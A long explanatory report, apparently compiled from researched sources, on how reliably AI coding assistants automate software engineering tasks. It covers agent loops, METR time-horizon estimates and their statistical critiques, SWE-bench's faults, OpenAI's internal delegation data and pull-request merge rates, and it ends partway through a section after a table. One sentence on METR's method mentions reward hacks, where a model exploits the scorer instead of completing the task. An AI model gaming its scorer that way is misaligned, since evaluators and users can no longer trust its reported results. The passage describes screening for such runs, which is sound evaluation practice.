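# Which Software Engineering Tasks AI Coding Assistants Automate Reliably

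## How coding assistants work and what software engineering involves

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes or changes code. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Software engineering is broader than writing code and includes working out what a program should do, building it, and keeping it working for years as needs change.

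Developers have quickly adopted coding agents, the most independent kind of assistant. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use in April 2026, at 37% of all respondents and 40% of developers, up from 14% of respondents in 2025. A month or two of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two surveys reached different people, and Stack Overflow asked about agents for any kind of work.

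### Completion, chat and agents

Inline completion is the oldest form of coding assistant. As a developer types, the editor sends the surrounding code to a model and suggests a continuation, such as a line or a whole function. The developer accepts it with a keystroke or ignores it. GitHub Copilot brought inline completion to a wide audience after a preview in June 2021. With a chat assistant, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language, gets back code or an explanation, and copies the useful parts into the program by hand. ChatGPT made chat assistants familiar after its release in November 2022. A coding agent works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands, and using the results to continue.

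Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish coding assistants mainly by who executes the work. Completion and chat tools propose text that the developer must read, fit into the code and run. An agent operates the computer itself, while the developer states the task and checks the outcome. By their chronology, the tools of mid-2023 could not open a second file or run a test unprompted. The first widely used agents, Devin and SWE-agent, arrived around March 2024. Mass-market agents followed between November 2024 and June 2025, with agent modes in the editors Cursor and Windsurf, then in Copilot, and with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

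A second difference is the context available to the model. A completion tool depends on what the editor selects beforehand. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that an agent can search the code for what it needs. It can also use error messages to correct its own work.

Many products now combine these forms. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot has gained an agent mode that edits several files and uses the command line, and that Cursor has changed from a chat-based editor into a full agent environment. It is therefore hard to tell from a product's name which kind of tool is being used, and the Copilot studied in 2022 was quite different from the Copilot of 2026. Claude Code was the most common of these products in mid-2026. According to JetBrains, 39% of professional developers used it at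 work, compared with 21% for Copilot, 16% for Codex and 12% for Cursor.

### One small change from start to finish

Developers keep a program in a repository, which stores all its files and the history of every change to them. Most repositories also contain a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the main program and compare the results with the expected ones. Fault reports and feature requests arrive as issues, which are short notes in a shared list.

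Suppose an online shop's issue list includes a bug that applies a voucher a second time when a customer reloads the checkout page. A developer passes the issue to a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that connects the model to the computer. The harness sends the model a text containing general instructions, a list of available tools (such as those for running commands or editing files) and the issue.

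In OpenAI's Codex agent, the model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named tool with certain inputs (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. The growing text serves as the model's memory of the task.

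In the shop's case, the first tool call might search the repository for the word "voucher" and return a list of files. The next calls open two of them, one of which contains the function that calculates the total price. The model then writes an edit that makes the program ignore any further voucher if the order already has one. The agent runs the test suite, and one test fails because the shop allows customers to combine two different vouchers. The agent adds the error message to the text the model reads, and the model writes a new edit so that the program ignores a voucher only if the same code is already on the order. Now all the tests pass. The agent adds a test that reproduces the original fault, so that it cannot return unnoticed, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the program, with a summary for the reviewer.

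The change next goes through automated build checks, usually called continuous integration, which assemble the program on a clean machine and rerun the test suite, often with scans for security or style problems. In code review, another developer reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges it into the shared code. The last step is deployment, which puts the new version on the machines that customers use. Agents now take part in this process on a large scale. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests by five leading agents across more than 61,000 repositories in six months.

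Settings determine how much of this a person watches. Developers can always allow a tool, allow it case by case, or forbid it, as Robbes and colleagues describe. Always allowing it frees the developer to do something else, but then nobody looks at the steps in between.

A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited, and long tasks can exceed it. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what matters, but details from early in the task may be lost.

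The loop is good at repairing mistakes that show up in a result, such as a failed test. If the shop's test suite had contained no test for two different vouchers, the first edit would have passed, and the shop would have started to refuse vouchers it had promised to honour. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors often stay hidden. It covers 1,794 runs by seven models on command-line tasks, with each model used in three harnesses. Human annotators examined the 1,184 runs that failed, counting one piece of reasoning plus one action as a step. In half of the failures, the decisive error had happened by step 7. The median failed run was past recovery at about step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble came at about step 16. The models date from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were among them), so the failure rate is out of date. The order of events is the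 more lasting finding because it follows from how the loop works. Until some result contradicts the error, the text contains nothing the model can use to correct it.

### The work around the code

The voucher repair also depended on decisions that aren't recorded in the issue. Someone at the shop had decided that customers may combine vouchers. Most engineering work starts with finding out what customers, managers or the law require and recording it in a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Someone had also made the design decision to calculate the price in a single function, so the repair was needed in one place instead of nine. Design at the scale of a whole system is called architecture. It divides the system into parts and sets the rules by which they depend on one another, and it is hard to change later. Testing and review come after the code. Somebody then has to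 operate the system for as long as it runs, which means watching it, responding when it breaks and installing security updates. Data work continues throughout, from deciding how to store the shop's orders to answering the sales manager's questions about them.

Developers spend a modest part of their week typing new code. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers at Microsoft in June and July 2024 about how they had divided their last five working days among sixteen activities. The 484 who answered spent about 12% of their time on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing code. These are self-reports from one company, only 8% of those invited responded, and a security drive was under way at the time. The share spent on coding also depends on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares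 several such studies, mentions one in which the share rises above 60% once coding includes debugging, refactoring (rewriting code so that it is easier to work with but does the same thing) and similar work. Under the narrow definition, an assistant that only typed code would leave most of the week unchanged.

Engineering tasks also differ in what makes them hard. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by three measures. The first is scope, which runs from a single function to an entire repository, and the second is logical complexity, the amount of reasoning a task demands. A task can rank high on one and low on the other. Refactoring often needs little reasoning, yet a small change may spread through the whole repository. A difficult programming-contest problem fits in one function but can defeat most professionals. Moving a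 bank's old COBOL programs to a modern language is hard on both measures, because the code is vast and the business rules inside it are difficult to make out. The third measure is the level of human intervention, which ranges from a person who hands over small snippets to one who only looks at the finished result.

### Databases and SQL

Most business software keeps its information in a relational database, which stores data in tables. A table resembles a sheet in a spreadsheet: each row is one item, such as an order, and each column is one property, such as its date. The shop might have a table of customers and a table of orders, with a customer number in every order to link the two. The schema is the description of the tables, their columns and these links. A join combines rows from two tables by matching such a link, and a SQL query is a request to the database in SQL, the standard language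 for the purpose. This one adds up the year's orders by country:

```sql
SELECT customers.country, SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE orders.order_date >= '2026-01-01'
GROUP BY customers.country;
```

A developer can learn to read such queries in an afternoon, but reading this one isn't enough to determine whether it answers the question "how much did we sell in each country this year?" The amount column may include sales tax or orders that customers later returned, and the developer couldn't tell from the query or its result. The company's documentation may explain what the column includes, or only the accounts department may know.

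### The view of 2023 and 2024

Many developers in 2023 and 2024 thought assistants could handle boilerplate, meaning code whose form is largely fixed by convention, but could not be trusted with architecture or business data. This was reasonable given the tools they had. A completion tool worked from the code near the cursor, while an architecture is spread across the whole repository and partly held in the memories of the people who built it. A chat assistant usually had no access to the company's database. Results on SWE-bench, a test in which a model receives a real issue with its repository and must produce a change that resolves it, also supported their doubts. In late 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks, according to Quispe and Xu.

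MIT's *Can AI really code?* (July 2025) still describes a similar division of labour, with a future in which AI takes on the drudgery and leaves architecture and design to people. By then the drudgery had grown to include refactoring and migrating old systems, although the researchers interviewed for the article thought even that was some way off. One obstacle they named was that every company's code is different, so a model trained on public code writes calls to functions that do not exist.

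The tools have changed a great deal since. By May 2025 the best score on a human-checked set of SWE-bench tasks was above 70%. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) dates the turning point to November 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5. He describes it as the first model with which Claude Code usually got everyday coding problems right without repeated correction. That is one experienced user's judgement, but it gives a sense of how recent the change is. The following sections test the older view against one kind of work at a time.

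Three companies released new leading models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, available only to approved organisations. A day later, Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) described Gemini 4 Carbon as the company's strongest model. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. It comes in two versions, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

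Companies that make coding assistants now claim the tools can do much more than write boilerplate. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, credits the model with "strong architectural judgment" and the ability to take on large, loosely defined problems across several repositories. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a less favorable outside test of six models on real tasks from the work of the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

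## What reliable automation means and how it is measured

A model can resolve most of the issues in a benchmark and still fall short of what an employer expects, as the best models did in Epoch AI's trial. This is partly because "the model can do this task" has at least four meanings: the model has solved the task once, it solves the task every time, other people accept its work, or nobody needs to check its work. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next.

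### Four meanings of success

Solving a task once shows that a model can do it, but one success in ten attempts is of little use unless software can identify the correct attempt. Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. Because pass@1 is an average over tasks, it doesn't show whether the model would solve the same tasks if it tried them again.

AI models tend to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, so retrying helps much less than their average success rate suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 (OpenAI's leading model in August 2025) always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt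 at the mixed third is a coin toss, six attempts at every task would produce at least one success on about 66% of the tasks and six successes on about 34%. If every attempt at every task were a coin toss, pass@1 would still be 50%, but those figures would be 98% and under 2%. The same consistency lets developers learn which jobs a model handles well.

Acceptance depends on the people who receive the work. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The agents often wrote working code that was not easily usable as it stood, because of thin test coverage, formatting faults or poor general quality. The rate at which developers merge agents' pull requests measures acceptance more directly, although a merge also depends on how carefully the reviewer checked the code.

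Automation without human review is the hardest standard to meet, and a high success rate is not enough. If an agent is right 95 times in 100 and nobody can tell which five results are wrong, somebody still has to read all hundred. An oracle, which is a check that tells right results from wrong ones, can replace that reader. Examples include a test suite or an older program whose output the new one must match. With a good oracle, even a mediocre success rate may be tolerable, because the check catches the failures. The serious problem is the silent error, a wrong result that looks plausible and runs without an error message.

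### When handing over a task saves time

A short calculation shows how these quantities combine. Let H be the time a developer needs to do the task by hand. Delegating it costs C minutes in every case, for writing the instructions and checking the result. With probability p the result is right, and there is nothing more to pay. With probability 1 − p it is wrong. The developer notices some of the wrong results and then does the task by hand after all, at a cost of H. A share m of the failures goes unnoticed, and each of these costs L, which covers the damage as well as the work of finding and repairing the fault later. The average cost of a failure is then (1 − m)H + mL, and delegation saves time when

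C + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL] < H

Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, delegating it takes 10 minutes of instructions and checking, and the model succeeds 80% of the time. If the developer notices every failure and then does the task by hand, delegation takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes on average, a saving of almost two thirds. If half the failures go unnoticed and each of those adds ten hours of work, the average rises to 10 + 0.2 × (30 + 300) = 76 minutes, which is longer than writing the code by hand, even though the model's success rate is still 80%.

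The table also shows two ways to fix the second case, a better model and a longer check. All the numbers are illustrative, with H at 60 minutes and L at 600.

| Success rate p | Instructions and checking C | Unnoticed share of failures m | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 min | 0 | 22 min |
| 80% | 10 min | 0.5 | 76 min |
| 90% | 10 min | 0.5 | 43 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 0.1 | 48 min |

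When no failures are hidden (m = 0), the condition becomes p > C/H. A 17% success rate would then be enough for the one-hour task, which is why people get good use out of unreliable tools when failures are obvious. If half the failures are hidden, the same task needs a success rate of about 85%.

The formula also shows how much time a review is worth. If extra checking lowers the share of failures that go unnoticed from m₀ to m₁, it is worth up to (1 − p)(m₀ − m₁)(L − H) minutes. In the example, cutting that share from 0.5 to 0.1 justifies up to 43 minutes of reading. If the model succeeded 99% of the time, the same cut would justify only about two minutes. A person can reasonably stop checking when failures are very rare, when an oracle already catches them, or when a missed failure does little harm.

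The formula makes several questionable simplifications. It leaves out the agent's running time, on the assumption that the developer does something else meanwhile. It treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a developer can often repair one or ask again. It also uses an average for L, which can hide rare but severe faults: a mean of 600 minutes could come from ninety-nine harmless faults and one that results in a thousand lost hours. C may also be large. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight such cases, in which much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. Understanding an old scientific program well enough to judge the new version is already a good part of the job.

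### How METR estimates time horizons

To use the formula, a developer needs a rough estimate of p for the task at hand. The best-known attempt to relate success to task size is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR first pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR then gives every task to the model six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the model exploited the scorer instead of completing the task.

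METR next fits a curve to the results. In the original version, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out in detail, the probability p that a model solves a task of length t follows

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α represents the model's general ability, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(α/β). An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon.

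The ratio between the two horizons thus depends only on β, which is small. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that reports METR's figures for GPT-5, gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. That is a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half doublings, which puts β near 0.56. Doubling the length of a task therefore cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little under half. If β had been 3, success would have fallen sharply near the two-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would have been about 100 minutes.

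The slope is gentle because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Among tasks of the same length, GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others, and the ones it never solves become rare only at much shorter lengths. A stricter 95% standard would shrink GPT-5's horizon further, to about four minutes on the same curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

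A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than an experienced employee, could finish in two hours. The tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, unlike much office work.

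### The November 2026 update

In its first results, published in March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks introduced in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

By then the test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The other lengths were estimates. As a result, the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR,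 does not take the figure literally. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a task set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the 50% horizon. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about seven hours at 80%.

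For the update, METR also tested models on work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. They do agree that models have improved at such work and remain weaker at it than at coding.

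One cause is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. A test suite can score an attempt in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. An oracle therefore catches errors in use and also provides scores for training. Applying the 3.6-month doubling to work that lacks an oracle would be a mistake. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

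### The statistical critique

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models in October 2026, before the update. They questioned the straight line in METR's formula, which implies that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount, whether that time grows from three minutes to six or from three hours to six.

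They replaced the line with a flexible curve that never reverses direction and is shared by all the models. Their fuller version also gives each task a hidden difficulty, which depends on human time, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a remainder that neither explains. They compared the approaches by repeatedly fitting the curves to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. Their versions predicted better than METR's.

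The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so three-minute and half-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

This has little effect on current models' 50% horizons, which passed the flat stretch in 2025. It makes horizons at high success rates the least certain, and those are the ones a developer would most like to know. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes fell inside the flat stretch, as did the 95% horizon of four minutes calculated above. Within that stretch, a slight change in ability moves the horizon a long way.

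Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time predicts difficulty well overall. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also supports the growth trend. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own revision in January, which used new tasks and new testing software, had a similar effect. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The pace of growth is therefore more certain than any single horizon, which is accurate to within a factor of about two.

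### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative

SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of SWE-bench tasks, scores a patch by running test cases from the developers who fixed the original issue. This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but the benchmark has faulty tests and contamination, both of which OpenAI analyzed in February 2026.

The tests can be faulty because developers wrote them to accompany one particular fix. For example, if the online shop's voucher repair became a benchmark task, the test might look for the words "Voucher already used" because the original repair displayed them on the checkout page. If the issue never mentioned those words, a model that repaired the fault properly but displayed "This voucher is already on your order" would fail.

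Contamination means that the answers were in a model's training data. The issues and their fixes come from public repositories, so a model trained on that code may reproduce a fix from memory. Its success is then weak evidence of how it would perform on a company's private code.

The two defects make each other worse near the top of the scale. If the tests for ten tasks in every hundred reject sound solutions, a model that works only from the issue will stop at about 90%, however skilled it is. A model that has memorized the original fix, down to the wording of the message, can score higher. Near that limit, a rising score may reflect memorization, and a growing share of the unsolved tasks are broken. Differences of a point or two between leading models therefore can't be read as differences in skill.

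The defects matter less when interpreting the long rise in scores since late 2023. Memorization may have contributed to that rise too, but users also noticed the tools improving on code that no model had seen. At the end of 2026, the benchmark is no longer much use for choosing between assistants, and even a perfect score would cover only bounded changes that somebody had already described.

### Tasks delegated at OpenAI

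Benchmarks use tasks prepared for testing, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, examines what the company's own research staff ask coding agents to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

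The kind of work made at least as much difference as its length. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but on only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a contrast between watching tests and writing core code. A likely explanation, though only a guess from the nature of the work, is that numbers show the condition of a training run, while serving code has to be both correct and fast on many machines.

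An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company scored such tasks up to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the success rate. If agents succeeded in 46 of 100 clear cases and another 50 were unclear, the true rate could be anywhere between 31% and 64%. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. If the November figures rest on the same method, they are uncertain for the same reason.

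The staff also chose what to delegate. People learn not to delegate tasks that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate even if the models did not improve. But the September report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would lower the rate. Since the work was probably getting harder, the doubling in seven months most likely reflects a real improvement.

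Whether a 46% success rate is good enough depends on the other terms in the delegation formula. If all failures are visible, delegating a three-hour task saves time as long as instructions and checking take less than 0.46 × 180, or about 83 minutes. The limit is 45 minutes at the 25% success rate for serving code, and 142 minutes at 79%. Hidden failures reduce the time saved quickly. If checking takes half an hour and each unnoticed failure takes up ten hours, delegation at a 46% success rate takes an average of about 150 minutes when one failure in ten goes unnoticed. When one in four does, the average rises to about 184 minutes, which is longer than the 180 minutes the task takes without delegation.

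This somewhat understates the agents' usefulness, because a task that needed intervention could still succeed. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent has still saved most of a day. The formula also omits the cost of computing. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

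### Naam's argument and the replies

Agents fail on most half-day tasks inside the company that built them, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of a working week. Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon charts and the forecasts that extend them badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

Naam compares horizons at 80% success from company data with estimates of what METR's test would show. The company data are OpenAI's internal data and similar data that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Because METR hasn't measured every model, Naam estimates the horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026,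 the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The last two rows of this table give horizons for a rough check of this claim, calculated by drawing a straight line like METR's through the published success rates at the midpoints of the two bands.

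| Work delegated at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they come from a curve based on only two points and extended to tasks much shorter than either band, but the October result is close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's ratios. Agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks but still failed at some short ones. The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, compared with nearly four at METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

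Naam's article lists three of critics' objections, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong yardstick. This objection has some merit, because the 26.7-hour horizon is converted from other benchmarks and exceeds the 16 hours up to which METR trusted its previous test. The conversion could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed data, so outsiders can't test this. But even a large lead would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than the benchmarks imply.

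The most serious objection concerns impossible tasks. METR removes tasks that prove confusing or badly scored, but researchers' requests are not filtered this way, and some are impossible because the data is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon for agents or people. This would explain an 80% horizon that stays flat while the 50% horizon rises. To settle this, OpenAI would have to measure how often its human researchers succeed at the same requests.

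METR and OpenAI also measure hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long its researchers' own tasks would take a person. If that person already knows the project, they would get more done in an hour than METR's newcomers, and some of the gap between the two organizations' figures comes from this difference.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon should not be read as the length of job a company can hand over, and METR gives much the same warning about its own figures. The ratios are less reliable, because they compare tidy tasks with untidy ones at the success rate where a few hopeless requests distort the result most. The spread from 25% to 79% within one organisation is more useful for deciding what to delegate, because it shows that the length of a task is a poor guide unless the kind of work is also known.

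## Boilerplate and other routine code

At OpenAI, the kind of task affected agents' success at least as much as the task's length. Boilerplate ought to be the easiest kind, because convention leaves the developer little to decide. The convention may come from the programming language, from a framework (a ready-made skeleton for one type of program) or from the rest of the repository. In the online shop, boilerplate includes data classes, which list the fields of an order and their types; the configuration file that gives the database's location; and the endpoints, the addresses at which the program accepts requests to create, read, update or delete an order. Much documentation also leaves little to decide, as do most dependency updates, which move a program to a newer version of an outside library.

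Boilerplate can be long. Data classes for forty tables can run to two thousand lines without anyone having to make a decision. A rule for combining vouchers takes only a line or two, but it depends on the shop's policy. Code can also be easy to write without being boilerplate. Any programmer can sort a list of orders, but somebody has to choose between the order date and the delivery date.

Most routine code mixes many lines of convention with a few decisions. This Python endpoint deletes an order:

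```python
@app.delete("/orders/{order_id}")
def delete_order(order_id: int, user: User = Depends(current_user)):
    order = db.get(Order, order_id)
    if order is None:
        raise HTTPException(status_code=404)
    db.delete(order)
    db.commit()
```

The framework dictates nearly every line. However, the function checks only that the user is logged in, not that the order belongs to them, so any customer could delete anyone's order. A good model will often add the missing check unprompted, but it can't determine whether the shop may delete orders or has to keep them for the tax office unless someone has written that down.

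### Why models write it well

When thousands of public repositories contain almost the same endpoint, a model's most likely continuation of the code is usually correct. But when the code depends on a rule specific to one business, the model is most likely to write another company's rule instead.

The repository contains local conventions that public code lacks. If the shop already has endpoints for customers, an agent can open the file that defines them and copy its names, error codes and permission checks. This prevents many of the calls to non-existent functions that MIT researchers described in 2025.

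Mistakes in boilerplate also tend to show up quickly. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects a misspelled field name, and a malformed configuration file stops the program from starting. A reviewer who has read many endpoints notices an odd one in seconds. In the delegation formula, both the effort of checking and the share of unnoticed failures are therefore low.

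The potential time savings are often small too. If a configuration change takes ten minutes by hand and four minutes to describe and check, a model breaks even by succeeding 40% of the time, but even a perfect model saves only six minutes. Savings are larger when one instruction produces a lot of code, such as all forty data classes, or when the developer uses inline completion, which needs no instruction.

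### The Copilot experiment of 2022

The best-known figure for routine code comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou et al., 2023), which reports an experiment run in May and June 2022, shortly before Copilot's general release. Ninety-five freelance programmers tried to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, 45 of them with Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

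Participants had very little to decide. They wrote a toy server that only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, in a format set by web standards, without handling real network requests. The instructions gave the right status code for each case, and participants could read the twelve tests their program had to pass. They earned between $20 and $160 depending on their speed, and the researchers did not examine code quality. The experiment is therefore a fair test of writing boilerplate, but its results are a poor guide to other software engineering work.

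People often took the result as such a guide anyway. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls it the most repeated productivity number in its sources and notes that every later extension to a broader population produced a smaller one. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) summarizes a study of more than 400 developers at ZoomInfo, which also found Copilot useful for boilerplate but weak on business-specific logic. Both results describe tools that are now several generations old.

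### Which changes developers merge

Pull requests provide more recent evidence on a much wider range of work. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five agents had submitted to public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Developers merged 71% of the pull requests.

The table gives merge rates for ten kinds of change. Codex wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, so it has its own column. Ehsani and colleagues publish the combined rate for five of these kinds. The other combined rates and the last column are calculated here from their figures for each agent.

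| Kind of change | Pull requests | All five agents | Codex | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3,887 | 84% | 92% | 68% |
| Continuous integration scripts | 411 | 79% | 86% | 66% |
| Tests | 2,356 | 79% | 84% | 45% |
| Code style | 188 | 78% | 85% | 62% |
| Build set-up | 627 | 74% | 87% | 55% |
| New features | 14,450 | 71% | 81% | 49% |
| Refactoring | 2,288 | 70% | 80% | 55% |
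| Housekeeping | 896 | 69% | 84% | 56% |
| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 64% | 82% | 46% |
| Performance | 340 | 55% | 68% | 35% |

The combined column exaggerates some differences. Tests and bug fixes have almost equal merge rates within each of the last two columns, but their combined rates are 79% and 64%. This is because Codex, whose pull requests developers merged most often, wrote 86% of the test changes and only 54% of the bug fixes. Documentation's advantage is more solid, since it had a higher merge rate than features or bug fixes for all five agents.

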